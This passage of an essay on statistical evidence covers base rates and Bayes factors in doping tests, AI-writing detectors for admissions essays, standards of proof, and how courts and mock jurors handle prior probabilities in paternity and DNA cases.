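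Berry had also questioned how the authorities set limits for substances that the body produces itself. In response, Bowers cites several studies, including one in which none of 1,200 women exceeded the limit for a steroid by-product. That result is reassuring, but it would still occur about 5% of the time if 1 clean woman in 400 exceeded the limit. At that rate, an agency would wrongly flag 25 of every 10,000 clean women it tested. The true rate may be far lower, especially if all 1,200 women were well below the limit, but the count alone isn't enough to establish that.

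Sottas, Saudan and colleagues announced "a paradigm shift" in testing in *Doping* (2008), a letter replying to Berry. Bowers mentions one such change, the use of reference ranges based on an athlete's own results, which should help athletes whose natural levels are unusual. The dispute continued in 2009, when K. Faber, in slides for the conference Play the Game, rejected cycling's claim that it assesses riders' profiles on principles similar to those of forensic science.

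The anti-doping code requires proof to a panel's comfortable satisfaction, "given the seriousness of the allegation". Bowers defends this standard over proof beyond reasonable doubt because anti-doping agencies can't compel testimony and have little power to obtain other evidence. The cost rule doesn't support that argument. A ban harms an innocent athlete just as much when evidence is hard to get, so weak powers of investigation don't lower k, but only make agencies reach the threshold less often.

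### A test for misconduct that is common

The cases so far involve misconduct that is rare, or that the authorities assume is rare. When misconduct is common, a modest test can be very reliable. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. A flag is correct about 16% of the time if 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% of the time if half of them are.

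The contrast was even larger at a real admissions office. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran a commercial detector, GPTZero, on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. Before ChatGPT was available, the detector flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants for at least one AI-written essay, and those flags were almost certainly all false. The detector flagged 56.1% of applicants in 2025, when the programme explicitly banned AI writing.

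These two figures are enough to estimate how reliable a 2025 flag is, without a separate estimate of the prior. If the false-positive rate was still 0.8%, at least 55.7% of applicants must have submitted AI-written essays to produce that many flags. At most 44.3% were therefore honest, and 0.8% of those is about 0.35% of all applicants. Since 56.1% of applicants were flagged, at most 0.6% of the flagged applicants were innocent. With the 1.4% false-positive rate of the worst earlier year, at most 1.1% were innocent, so at least 98.9% of the 2025 flags were correct. All of the same detector's flags in 2020 were wrong.

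The calculation assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same, but the rate could rise if honest applicants have begun to write more like the AI systems they read. Another university also cannot assume that the same rate applies to it. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on academic texts from before ChatGPT and found false-positive rates ranging from under 1% to nearly 100%. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the June 2026 version of GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while another detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19. A person's chance of being wrongly flagged also rises with the number of texts checked. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of individual essays, but 0.5% to 1.4% of honest applicants, who had at least five essays each, got a flag.

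Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better software can't remove these errors. A university generally doesn't know how a particular student writes, and some students' natural style overlaps with an AI system's. Any useful detector that judges only the text must therefore falsely accuse some of them. Garland concludes that detection scores should not be the only evidence in a misconduct case. The argument shows that the error rate can't be zero, but not that it must be high, and the admissions data suggest it can be under 1%. It is still a strong reason for looking beyond the average, since an average rate of 0.8% could hide a much higher rate for a student with an unusual style.

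A correct flag may also not prove misconduct. Schnell separates four claims: that a text resembles AI writing, that AI produced it, that this student used AI, and that doing so broke the rules. Each step needs further evidence. In a course that allows AI to correct grammar, a student could be wrongly accused even though the detector correctly identified AI use.

### When a high base rate lowers the standard

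Under the cost rule, the more common misconduct is in a group, the weaker the evidence needed to accuse any member, including the honest ones. GPTZero flagged 69.3% of the programme's international applicants in 2025 and 38.6% of its domestic ones. If the university used those rates as priors, with a cost ratio of 10, it would need a Bayes factor of 16 to accuse a domestic applicant but only 4.4 to accuse an international one. An honest international applicant could therefore lose a place on evidence less than a third as strong.

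*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) offers another way to choose a threshold, in which the decision-maker sets a "policy cap" on one kind of error, such as a false-positive rate of no more than 0.5%. This limits the average risk to honest people however many others cheat. But the probability that a flagged person is guilty also depends on how many people cheat. Suppose a detector catches every cheat and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If 1 person in 1,000 cheats, it flags about 5 innocent people for each guilty one. If half of them cheat, it flags about 1 innocent person for every 200 guilty ones. A university can use both rules, accusing a student only if the detector meets the cap and the posterior odds exceed k.

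Without some extra condition, the cost rule needs no evidence about the individual once the base rate is high enough. If 95% of applicants used AI, every applicant's prior odds would be 19 to 1, and a university with a cost ratio of 10 could reject them all without reading an essay. Philosophers of law call this the gatecrasher paradox, after the earlier example of a show where only 1 of the 10,000 spectators had paid. Punishing all of them would minimise the expected cost, since it would punish one innocent person and miss no guilty ones. Yet most people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on that figure alone.

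### Günther's threshold

Günther derives the threshold for a criminal conviction from a version of the cost rule in which a judge should have only two aims, to establish retributive justice and to avoid undeserved punishment. Correct verdicts therefore have no cost, and the judge ignores benefits such as deterrence. A false acquittal has a cost of 1 for any crime, while a false conviction has a cost of s, which rises with the severity of the sentence. Undeserved punishment is always worse than no punishment, so s is above 1, and a judge never convicts someone who is more likely to be innocent than guilty.

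Günther's decision to give every false acquittal the same weight, whatever the crime, is hard to defend. Günther's reason is that acquitted people suffer no undeserved punishment. But retributive justice, as Günther describes it, demands more punishment for murder than for theft, so acquitting a murderer departs further from it than acquitting a thief. If the weight of a false acquittal rose in proportion to the sentence, as the weight of a false conviction does, the ratio between the two would be the same for every crime, and there would be no reason for the thresholds of 91% for murder and 57% for theft to differ.

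Like Dahlman's presumed prior, Günther's account fails for screening because it doesn't take the prior from the base rate. With s at 10, the prior is 1/11, and the examiners would be 99.5% sure that each flagged candidate was guilty, although a third of those flagged are honest. The cost rule works only if the probabilities are realistic.

Günther leaves the gatecrasher paradox to future work. It might seem that a presumed prior solves it, because a judge who starts at 1/11 can't convict on a base rate. But the prosecution can present the same statistic as evidence. Suppose the judge thinks at first that each spectator, independently, has a probability p of having sneaked in, and then learns that exactly one paid. If the defendant paid, all 9,999 others must have sneaked in. If the defendant didn't pay, any one of the 9,999 others could be the payer. The Bayes factor for guilt is therefore:

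B = 9,999 × (1 − p) / p

Multiplying the likelihood ratio by the prior odds, p/(1 − p), gives posterior odds of 9,999 to 1 for any value of p. Günther's judge would have to convict, unless a separate rule excludes such evidence.

### Doubt under any reasonable prior

Abrams' account requires that the evidence leave no reasonable doubt under any reasonable prior, which makes a sensitivity analysis part of the standard of proof. Suppose a case depends on a doctor's testimony, and a juror with great faith in doctors is almost certain of guilt. If the juror accepts that a reasonable person might trust doctors somewhat less and would then have doubts, the juror must acquit despite their own confidence. Doubts that only a believer in a wild conspiracy theory would have don't count, because the juror can reject that prior as unreasonable.

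Abrams doesn't define doubt by a particular probability. If we say that a juror has doubts whenever the odds of guilt are k to 1 or less, and the Bayes factor is fixed, the lowest reasonable prior decides the case. Call it L. The evidence then proves guilt only if:

B > k × (1 − L) / L

If k is 10 and L is 1 in 10,000, B must be about 100,000. Higher priors don't change this requirement, so once someone shows that a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is also reasonable, there is no need to settle whether it is 1 in 20 or 1 in 200.

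Abrams argues for acquitting the gatecrashers by pointing to a juror who thinks that this particular defendant would never sneak in. That juror could learn that only one person paid and conclude that it was probably the defendant, but only if the juror also expected almost everyone else to sneak in. If a juror initially gives the defendant a 10% chance of having sneaked in and each of the others a 99.99% chance, the Bayes factor is about 1 and the defendant's probability of guilt stays near 10%. With a 50% chance for each of the others, the Bayes factor is 9,999 and the probability rises to 99.9%.

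It is also unclear why someone who knows nothing about the defendant may reasonably treat them as an exception. If that is allowed, a panel member could do the same for any flagged candidate. If the panel member started from a prior of 1 in a million, a flag would raise the probability of guilt only to about 1 in 500. The examiners could then never punish anyone because of a flag, however common copying was. Abrams avoids the paradox but makes statistical evidence much harder to use.

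A more direct way to separate the two cases is to ask whether the evidence depends on what the accused person did. If one more spectator had paid, the number who hadn't would have been 9,998 instead of 9,999, and the case against that spectator would have looked almost the same. If a copier had worked honestly, there would almost certainly have been no flag. A disciplinary body can therefore require evidence that depends on the accused person's conduct, as well as a high enough posterior probability. Under that rule, even if 95% of applicants used AI, the university would have to examine an applicant's essays before accusing them.

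### Who decides which priors are reasonable

Under Abrams' account, fact-finders decide which priors are reasonable. Two jurors could agree that the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty but disagree about whether the prosecution has proved it, because only one of them considers a very low prior reasonable. The account therefore replaces disagreement about the prior with disagreement about the range of reasonable priors. A panel eager to convict could reject every low prior as unreasonable, while one reluctant to convict could accept priors so low that it would never find anyone guilty.

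A disciplinary body can limit this freedom by using prevalence data to set its lowest acceptable prior before it sees any names, and then letting the accused argue for a lower one. Regan comes close to this in an example for in-person chess, dividing the face-value odds by 10,000, the more cautious end of the range.

Abrams also suggests that fact-finders work backwards, asking what they would have to assume to doubt the defendant's guilt and whether that assumption is unreasonable. For statistical evidence, this means finding the break-even prior. With a cost ratio of 10, it is about 1 in 200 for a flagged examination candidate. The true rate in the hall is 1 in 1,000, so someone could easily believe that fewer than 1 in 200 candidates copy, and the examiners should not impose a penalty. For a flagged applicant to the master's programme, the break-even prior is about 7% if the detector catches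 every AI user and about 14% if it catches half of them. Once the detector has flagged 56% of a year's applicants, nobody could reasonably believe that so few of them used AI.

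## What courts have allowed experts to say about the prior

A disciplinary body can agree on its lowest acceptable prior before it hears a case. Jurors can't, and most have probably never heard of a prior. An expert who testifies about a match can tell them only the strength of the match, give them a single probability of guilt, or show them how that probability changes with the prior. Courts have tried all three approaches, mostly in paternity disputes.

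### The proposal to give jurors a chart

In 1970 the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley published *A Bayesian Approach to Identification Evidence*. They imagined a murder in which a palm print on the knife matched the defendant and would match 1 person in 1,000. An expert would show the jurors a chart of possible priors with the posterior for each, so the expert wouldn't have to choose a prior. If a juror put the probability of guilt at 25% on the other evidence, the print would raise it to 99.7%, and even a prior of 1% would rise to 91%.

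The law professor Laurence Tribe replied in 1971 with *Trial by Mathematics*, which opposed almost all use of such calculations in criminal trials. The New Jersey Supreme Court summarised his main objections in *State v. Spann* (1993). One was that jurors might count a match twice, in their prior and again in the chart. Another was that the prosecution presents its evidence first, so jurors who see the chart then must put a number on the defendant's guilt before they have heard the defence. In *Probabilities and Proof* (1979), Ellman and Kaye suggested showing the chart only after all the other evidence, which would ease both problems.

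Tribe also worried about how stating an explicit number in court would affect the presumption of innocence. If jurors convict on a probability of 95%, they openly accept a 5% chance that the defendant is innocent. They would run the same kind of risk without a calculation, but wouldn't know its size. Calculating the probability more accurately wouldn't remove Tribe's concern, which was about everyone in the courtroom seeing the doubt expressed as a figure.

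A further objection was that two men with the same blood type could each have a 95% probability of being a child's father. This can't happen if the calculation includes both men. Ellman and Kaye describe a real case in which the mother named two possible fathers but only one was available for testing. He matched, and a doctor told the court that his probability of paternity was 74/75, or nearly 99%. Two and a half years later the court had the second man tested and he matched too, so each man's probability became about 50%. The first figure had been correct on the evidence available at the time, when there was only about a 1 in 37 chance that the second man would match.

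### Paternity suits and the hidden 50%

Ellman and Kaye thought a chart would work better in paternity suits than in murder trials. Someone might have planted the palm print on the knife, and the print couldn't show whether the killer acted with malice. It would be very hard to plant a man's genes in a child, and his intentions don't affect whether he is the father.

Experts in paternity suits were already using Bayes' rule, but few judges seemed to realise it. In *Cramer v. Morrison*, a California appeal court accepted testimony that there was a 98.3% chance that the defendant was the father. The expert routinely assumed a prior of 50%, regardless of the facts. As Ellman and Kaye point out, the figure would still have been 98.3% if the defendant had been in prison in another state when the child was conceived.

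With a prior of 50%, any evidence that favours paternity takes the probability past 50%, which is enough to win a civil case. The oldest blood-group test failed to exclude 86.6% of men on average. A match on that test has a Bayes factor of about 1.15, which would raise a prior of 50% to about 54%.

Experts could have based the prior on data instead. A study of 1,515 Polish paternity cases found that about 70% of the mothers' accusations were true, and a study of 1,000 New York cases found about 60%. Ellman and Kaye rejected these figures too, because an average is a poor guide to a case in which, for instance, the mother admits having had sex more often with another man. They also doubted that a court should admit such statistics, since no court would let a plaintiff suing for breach of contract prove that most defendants in such suits are found liable.

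Ellman and Kaye proposed a modified chart that the expert would use only to explain how strong the match was. With a blood type that 20% of men share, for example, the chart would show that a match raises a prior of 10% to 36% and a prior of 25% to 63%. Jurors wouldn't have to pick a row. Ellman and Kaye expected that many people couldn't turn their impression of the witnesses into a percentage, and that others would decide on a verdict and then choose a prior to fit it. They admitted they could only speculate about which presentation jurors would understand best. Researchers have since tested this in experiments.

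Ellman and Kaye also warned that a good chart can't make up for a poor investigation. Suppose a mother had sex about equally often with three men around the time of conception, and only one of them takes a test that 30% of men would match. If he matches, his probability of being the father rises from one third to 62.5%, and she could win her case. Ellman and Kaye would stop the case until she had the other two tested or explained why she couldn't. They calculate a 51% chance that at least one of the others would match. The chance is actually about 69%, which strengthens their argument for testing everyone. Their calculation treats the other two as men picked at random, but if the first man isn't the father, one of them must be, and he is certain to match.

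### *Plemel v. Walter*

Eight years later, Lent (1987), writing for the Oregon Supreme Court in *Plemel v. Walter*, turned much of this proposal into a rule. Dena Plemel had sued Brent Walter, claiming that he was the father of her child. Both said that they had had sex, but Plemel dated it to 11 September 1982 and Walter to a night in mid-August. A nurse practitioner testified that the child was conceived between 9 and 16 September and could not have been conceived in mid-August.

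The director of a university laboratory testified that Walter's "paternity index" was 178. A paternity index is a Bayes factor. It is the probability that the mother and a man with the accused man's blood markers would have a child with this child's markers, divided by the same probability for the mother and a man picked at random. For the ABO blood group, the child must have inherited a B gene from the father. Walter had one B gene and one other, so he would pass on the B gene half the time. A white man picked at random would pass on a B gene about 6.58% of the time, because that is the gene's frequency among white men. Dividing 0.5 by 0.0658 gives about 7.6, and multiplying the results for all 19 blood systems tested gives 178.

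The expert then told the jury that Walter's "chance of paternity" was 99.4%, that the chance he was not the father was 0.6%, and that he was "extremely likely" to be the father. The 99.4% is 178/179, which is the posterior probability only if the prior odds are 1. The jury found by nine votes to three that Walter was the father.

Lent ordered a new trial. The prior depends on the other evidence, including whose account of the date was true, and a geneticist is no better than a juror at judging that evidence. If Walter had been sterile, his index would still have been 178. Lent also compared the index to a raffle. Someone who buys 178 of 100,000 tickets is 178 times as likely to win as someone who buys one, but still has less than a 0.2% chance of winning.

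The court allowed experts to testify about the index on three conditions:

- The expert must explain that the index is not the probability that the defendant is the father. Labels such as "chance of paternity" need the same explanation.
- If the other side objects, the expert may not present any single figure as "the" probability of paternity. Experts may not call paternity "extremely likely" or "practically proven" either.
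- An expert who reports the index must, if asked, calculate the probability of paternity for several priors. They should run from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. If the expert fails to do so, the judge should tell the jury to ignore the index.

Experts therefore have to show several priors only when asked, though they may also do it unprompted. Lent thought the burden on laboratories would be small, because at least two in California already reported results for priors from 10% to 90%.

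The table shows some of the rows Oregon requires for an index of 178, with two extra rows for priors of 0.1% and 1%.

| Prior probability of paternity | Posterior probability | Required in Oregon? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Yes |
| 0.1% | 15.1% | No |
| 1% | 64.3% | No |
| 10% | 95.2% | Yes |
| 30% | 98.7% | Yes |
| 50% | 99.4% | Yes |
| 90% | 99.9% | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | Yes |

Every required prior from 10% to 90% gives a posterior above 95%, so a juror might reasonably conclude that the prior hardly matters. But the verdict changes at a prior of 1 in 179, which the Oregon chart omits. That omission does little harm in a paternity suit where both parties say they had sex, because few jurors would start below 10%. Copying the chart for an accusation of rare misconduct would be a serious mistake, because almost every plausible prior would fall between its first two rows.

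The explanation that Lent prescribed is also flawed. It requires experts to say that the index measures the chance that the defendant is the father compared with the chance that a randomly selected man is. Noble (2016), in *Alfred Ivey Jr. v. Commonwealth of Kentucky*, follows the law professor David Kaye in pointing out that the index compares the probabilities of the child's markers, not the probabilities of paternity. Lent's wording is correct only if the two men were equally likely to be the father before the test, which is the kind of assumption that Lent wanted to expose.

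### Is a prior of 50% neutral?

Other American courts disagreed about whether experts could keep using 50%. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let the figure stand in *In Re Paternity of MJB* (Steinmetz, 1988). A laboratory report gave an index of 218 and a 99.54% chance of paternity, "assuming a 50% prior chance". State law let the jury see the report without hearing from an expert. The trial judge stopped the defence lawyer from arguing in closing that the 50% had no basis, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision because the defence had offered no expert or treatise to support the criticism. The court required no such support for the 50% itself, although the laboratory had given no basis for it.

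Wisconsin did require the mother to offer some evidence of sex during the possible period of conception before the jury saw the statistic. Steinmetz believed the calculation assumed that the couple had had sex. For the same reason, the court decided in *State v. Hartman*, a criminal case also from 1988, that prosecutors couldn't use the statistic to prove that sex had taken place. Steinmetz dissented.

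The New Jersey Supreme Court explained in *Spann* why this belief is wrong. A prior of 50% means only that the man is as likely to be the father as not, which assumes a substantial chance that he had sex with the mother, but not that he did. If we know that exactly one of two men had sex with her, and have no reason to suspect one more than the other, each has a prior of 50%, even though one of them did not have sex with her.

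New Jersey judges overturned the conviction of a prison officer accused of having sex with an inmate, which was a crime whether or not she consented. The state's expert put the probability that he had fathered the inmate's child at 96.55%. Her calculation assumed a 50% prior, which she called "neutral", and she said that the test's objectivity was "one of the beauties of the test". Jurors who thought the other evidence made paternity only 25% likely had no way of knowing that the probability would then fall to about 90%.

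Her figures were inconsistent. She testified that the tests excluded 99% of the relevant men, which with a 50% prior would give a probability of about 99%. The 96.55% corresponds to a Bayes factor of 28, as though the tests had excluded only about 96.4% of those men. The judges had to work this out themselves because nobody had explained it at the trial.

The judges left it to the trial court to decide whether an expert could present the calculation in a criminal case at all. If the court allowed such testimony again, they wanted the jury to see a range of priors, for example from 10% to 90%. They would also have barred phrases such as "very likely" and required testimony from someone qualified in mathematics as well as genetics. They ordered a new trial even though they thought it almost inconceivable that these jurors would have started with a prior below 50%.

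A year later, Connecticut's judges went further and held that the calculation conflicts with the presumption of innocence, using the argument about a prior of zero described earlier. Callahan also declined to approve a chart, even one meant only to educate the jury, but limited the decision to sexual assault cases. The expert's figure of 99.97% came from a paternity index of 3,496. Callahan estimated that about 20 men in Connecticut of the relevant age and ethnic group could have been the father. If they had all been equally likely, each would have had about a 5% probability. A chart would have shown the jury how the same test could give 5% or 99.97% depending on the prior, so Callahan's estimate is a good argument for allowing one.

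### Stronger tests and weaker objections

The question reached Kentucky's highest court again in 2016, when DNA tests were much stronger. A man convicted of rape challenged the 50% prior behind a 99.9999% probability of paternity. Noble accepted that 50% is "not a truly neutral number" and gave an example from Kaye. Suppose a man has had a vasectomy, and his chance of having fathered the child was one in a million before the test. With a paternity index of 178, the usual method assumes a 50% prior and gives a 99.44% probability of paternity, but the correct probability is about 0.02%.

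The conviction stood because the index in the actual case was 11.9 million. The expert had told the jury that even a prior of 1% would give a probability of 99.9991%. Noble considered this testimony a version of the chart, and didn't decide whether Kentucky's courts should require a chart.

Damoorgian (2025), in *Randolph Thomas v. State of Florida*, also accepted the 50% prior. The Florida appeal court followed rulings from Texas, Kentucky and Illinois and rejected Connecticut's, reasoning that the presumption of innocence doesn't oblige jurors to assume that the defendant couldn't possibly have committed the crime. That is a good answer to the argument for a prior of zero, but it doesn't justify starting at 50%. A 50% prior does affect the result, although the state's expert had told the jury that it "has no effect whatsoever on the posterior probability". Multiplying the likelihood ratio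 by prior odds of 1 leaves it unchanged only because the expert has assumed even odds.

The next table shows how much the assumption mattered in each case. The last column replaces the 50% prior with 1 in 1,000, an illustrative figure that is far too low for most of these defendants.

| Case | Paternity index | With a 50% prior | With a prior of 1 in 1,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spann*, New Jersey | 28 | 96.55% | 2.7% | New trial |
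| *Plemel*, Oregon | 178 | 99.4% | 15% | New trial |
| *M.J.B.*, Wisconsin | 218 | 99.54% | 18% | Upheld |
| *Skipper*, Connecticut | 3,496 | 99.97% | 78% | New trial |
| *Ivey*, Kentucky | 11.9 million | over 99.9999% | 99.99% | Upheld |
| *Thomas*, Florida | 287 million | over 99.9999% | over 99.999% | Upheld |

The courts in the recent cases could therefore reach a sensible result without settling the dispute about the prior, but their rulings are poor precedents for cases with weaker evidence. A judge who relied on the Kentucky ruling to accept a 50% prior when the Bayes factor was 28 would repeat the mistake that the New Jersey court corrected.

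Some legislatures have written the 50% prior into law. In New York, a test result of at least 95% creates a presumption of paternity, which the man can try to rebut. In *In re M. v. Marvin S*, a court held that a laboratory could use a 50% prior to calculate this figure despite evidence that the man had a fertility problem. In North Carolina, the judges in *Cole v. Cole* warned that the calculation is likely to overestimate the probability substantially when it ignores such evidence. The man in that case had a calculated probability of 95.98%, although it was undisputed that he had had a vasectomy. According to Noble, the court reversed the finding that he was the father. His paternity index was about 24, so if the vasectomy had reduced his prior to 1 in 1,000, his probability of paternity was about 2%.

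The two decisions can be reconciled. With the prior fixed at 50%, a result of 95% corresponds to a Bayes factor of 19, so New York's rule sets how strong a test must be before the man has to rebut it. That is a reasonable use of the number, as long as the court then considers his fertility and nobody mistakes the 95% for the probability that he is the father.

### R v Adams and the jury's questionnaire

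In the English trial of Denis Adams, whose DNA matched a rapist's, all the other evidence pointed to innocence. The victim did not pick him out of a line-up and said he didn't fit her description. She had described a man in his twenties, while Adams was 37. His girlfriend also gave him an alibi. The defence feared that the DNA figures would overwhelm this evidence unless jurors put numbers on it too. The statistician Peter Donnelly explained Bayes' rule to the jury, and the judge told them they could use it if they wished.

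The jury convicted Adams. In 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge hadn't told jurors how to weigh the evidence if they didn't want to use Bayes' theorem. At the retrial, statisticians from both sides designed a questionnaire for the jury. One question was how likely the victim would be to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker, and how likely if he was not. Jurors could write their answers in boxes and combine them with a formula.

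Suppose a juror started with prior odds of 1 to 200,000, based on the number of local men. The juror might think the victim had a 10% chance of saying this about her real attacker and a 90% chance of saying it about an innocent man, which is a Bayes factor of 1/9. The girlfriend's evidence might be half as probable if Adams was guilty as if he was innocent. Before the DNA evidence, the odds of guilt would then be 1 to 3.6 million. The prosecution's match probability of 1 in 200 million would raise them to about 56 to 1, a probability of 98%. The defence's lowest estimate of the DNA's strength, 1 in 2 million, would give only 36%. Someone who heard only the two match probabilities might think that either one proved guilt.

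The second jury also convicted, and in 1997 the Court of Appeal dismissed Adams's appeal. The judges strongly criticised juries' use of Bayes' theorem, which they thought drew jurors into unnecessary theory and away from their proper task of weighing the evidence together, using common sense. The court had also objected that different jurors would choose very different numbers, and that the numbers would make personal judgements look objective.

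Jurors also disagree when they don't use numbers, so the formula doesn't cause the disagreement. Overlap between the items of evidence is a better reason for caution. The victim's failure to pick Adams out of the line-up and her statement that he didn't match her description are largely the same evidence, so jurors shouldn't give each a full Bayes factor. They would have to allow for such overlaps in their answers, and even Donnelly had doubts about whether the approach was practical.

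The Court of Appeal preferred a simpler explanation. If the match probability is 1 in 20 million, the judge can tell jurors that about two or three other people in Britain would also match, and ask them to decide from the rest of the evidence whether the defendant is guilty. This still uses Bayes' rule. In a population of 60 million, each person starts with a 1 in 60 million chance of being the source of the DNA, and the match makes the defendant one of about four candidates. Jurors then adjust that 1 in 4 by judgement, without a formula. The method is easy to follow, but it can leave out close relatives, who are much more likely to match than strangers. Adams had a half-brother in his twenties whose DNA nobody tested.

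### Giving the prior to the court

Many forensic scientists avoid these problems by keeping the prior out of their reports. Under the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting, experts report only the Bayes factor and don't say how probable either side's account is. The part on interpretation in ISO 21043, a more recent international standard for forensic science, also allows experts to report likelihood ratios. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken likewise defend having experts report the Bayes factor and leaving the prior to the court.

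In the Kentucky case, Justice Venters would have preferred this solution. He agreed that the conviction should stand, but thought it improper to use a prior probability of sex to prove that sex had occurred. According to guides for lawyers that he cited, choosing a prior can mean choosing between contested facts, "a role properly reserved to the fact-finder". The paternity index alone would have been strong evidence for the prosecution.

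The division works well when the prior depends on which witnesses are telling the truth. The expert in *Plemel*, for example, had no special knowledge of what happened in August or September 1982. But when an expert reports only a Bayes factor, jurors must do the hardest part, choosing a prior and applying the Bayes factor to it, without help. The New Jersey judges expected most jurors to struggle to work out what a likelihood ratio meant for the case, and the Dutch judges in the collision case had a Bayes factor of more than a million but lacked the information they needed to choose a prior.

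An expert who leaves out the prior still relies on some contested assumptions. The expert in *Spann* compared the defendant with black men in North America, without explaining why the father had to be black. An expert always has to decide who the "random man" might be, which is partly a judgement about the facts of the case.

A more basic objection is that an expert sometimes knows the base rate better than anyone else in court. Jurors can judge whether a mother or an alleged father is lying about a date because they have experience of people who lie, but they have no comparable experience of how many nurses murder patients or how many chess players cheat by using a computer. If the expert may not tell them the base rate, they will probably guess it or treat the Bayes factor as the odds of guilt.

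Lent's reply would be that a trial exists to find out whether this accusation is true, so it is unfair to decide it by how often other accusations are. This objection has force in paternity suits, where admitting the Polish and New York figures would have given every accused man a prior of 60% or 70% before anyone had looked at his case. For rare misconduct, however, excluding the base rate usually hurts the defendant, and can remove the most important number in the defence. An accused nurse or chess player would benefit from a prior of 1 in 10,000, but a jury that isn't given a base rate may start at 50% without noticing. Courts could avoid this by letting the expert report the base rate as separate evidence, with its source and the group it describes. The other side could then challenge it, and the fact-finder would still choose the prior.

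## How well jurors, judges and readers use these numbers

Letting an expert report the base rate helps only if the people who hear it can combine it with the Bayes factor. Most experiments on this have asked volunteers to play jurors in an invented trial.

The volunteers make three mistakes. In the examination hall example, the odds that a flagged candidate copied are 2 to 1. Someone who ignores the prior would give the same answer whether 1 candidate in 1,000 copied or 1 in 10. Someone who mistakes the Bayes factor for the posterior odds would say 2,000 to 1. Someone who gives strong evidence too little weight would raise their odds by much less than a factor of 2,000 after seeing the flag.

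Mistakes can also cancel out. A panel member who starts at 50% and lets the flag only double the odds ends up at 2 to 1, which is correct. If we teach this person to apply the full factor of 2,000 but they still start at 50%, they will be 99.95% sure of guilt. This is a serious problem for rare misconduct, because most of the experiments measured how far people moved from their starting point, not whether that starting point was reasonable.

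### Does it help to explain Bayes' rule?

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Bayes' Theorem in the Trial Process*, Faigman and Baglioni (1988) gave 180 continuing-education students a trial transcript with blood-group evidence and an expert's explanation of how to use it. The students virtually ignored both the statistics and the explanation, but they paid more attention when the blood group was AB, the rarest of the four main types, and when they had explicitly stated a prior. The effect of stating a prior suggests that doing so makes people more willing to revise it.

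Smith, Penrod and colleagues (1996), in *Jurors' Use of Probabilistic Evidence*, showed each of 189 people at the University of Minnesota one of 16 videotaped trials, and varied whether they received instruction in Bayes' theorem. Stronger evidence, statistical or not, changed the verdicts. The instruction didn't, and even with it people differed greatly in how much they over- or underused the statistics. But the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, because if about half the participants received the instruction, chance alone would typically produce a gap of several percentage points between the two groups' conviction rates.

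*Presenting Forensic Data*, a set of slides by Nance, Ferguson and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a chart of priors and posteriors did better. The participants were people whom the criminal courts in Kane County had called for jury duty but didn't need. They read about a rape case in which the victim had identified the defendant and his mother gave him an alibi. In one version, the laboratory had accidentally lost the semen sample. In the others, the sample matched the defendant, but the expert explained the match in different ways. One group learned that an innocent man had a 1 in 25 chance of matching by coincidence and a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching through laboratory error. Another group got the same figures, heard that the chance of a coincidental match gave a likelihood ratio of 25, and saw a chart that converted priors into posteriors.

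| What people were told | Average probability of guilt | Voted to convict |
|---|---|---|
| No forensic result | 36% | 3% |
| A match, without statistics | 60% | 24% |
| A match, with the two error rates | 48% | 28% |
| The same, with the ratio and the chart | 64% | 31% |
| What Bayes' rule would give | 88% | |

The ratio and chart together raised the average from 48% to 64%, which closed two fifths of the gap to 88%. In odds, the match with error rates had the effect of a Bayes factor of about 1.6, and adding the ratio and chart doubled that to 3.2. The slides put the correct factor at about 17.5. (With that factor and a prior of 36%, the posterior is 91%, so the 88% is slightly off.)

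It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the chart, because the slides give no result for people who heard the ratio but saw no chart. The chart group's average was also about the same as that of people who heard of a match but no statistics, so the chart may only have undone the damage from the 1 in 25 figure.

A bigger concern is that the chart only covered priors of 50%, 75% and 95%, with posteriors of 96%, 98.6% and 99.8%. The average starting point was 36%, below all three priors. Anyone who looked at the chart saw three very high probabilities of guilt, and might have become more confident without learning anything about Bayes' rule. A row for a prior of 1% would have shown a posterior of only 20%. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether a chart helps people see that evidence is too weak, which a chart about rare misconduct often has to do.

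Nance and Morris published an experiment in 2002 that also used a match frequency of 4%. The slides probably describe the same data, so the two shouldn't count as independent support. Their larger 2005 study, *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, again used an Illinois jury pool, but with a coincidental match probability of 1 in 40,000. Participants still gave the match too little weight, but some ways of presenting and explaining the probability reduced this error without encouraging fallacies that exaggerate the match's significance.

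Telling people an error rate doesn't ensure that they will use it correctly. In the 2005 research, some groups also heard that the laboratory wrongly reported a match once in 1,000 tests. This should have made them much less confident, because it cuts the Bayes factor from 40,000 to about 980. Instead, it either had no clear effect or made them more inclined to convict, perhaps because an expert who admits to errors seems more trustworthy.

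### How much of the underweighting is real?

Researchers have usually concluded that jurors undervalue forensic evidence, but part of the shortfall may come from how the researchers calculate the correct answer. The Kane County benchmark starts from 36%, the average prior of people who saw no forensic result. Suppose half of them thought guilt 2% likely and the other half 70%, which gives the same average. With a Bayes factor of 17.5, Bayes' rule would take the first half to 26% and the second to 98%. The average would be 62%, close to the 64% that the chart group gave. The real priors were probably less spread out, but any spread lowers the correct average. Smith and colleagues compared each person with a benchmark based on that person's own judgments and found only slight underuse overall.

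Jurors may also distrust a match for reasons the benchmark leaves out. If a juror puts the chance of a false match from laboratory error or planted evidence at 1 in 100, lowering the probability of a coincidental match from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million only doubles the Bayes factor, from about 50 to about 100, so the juror is right to react very little to the change.

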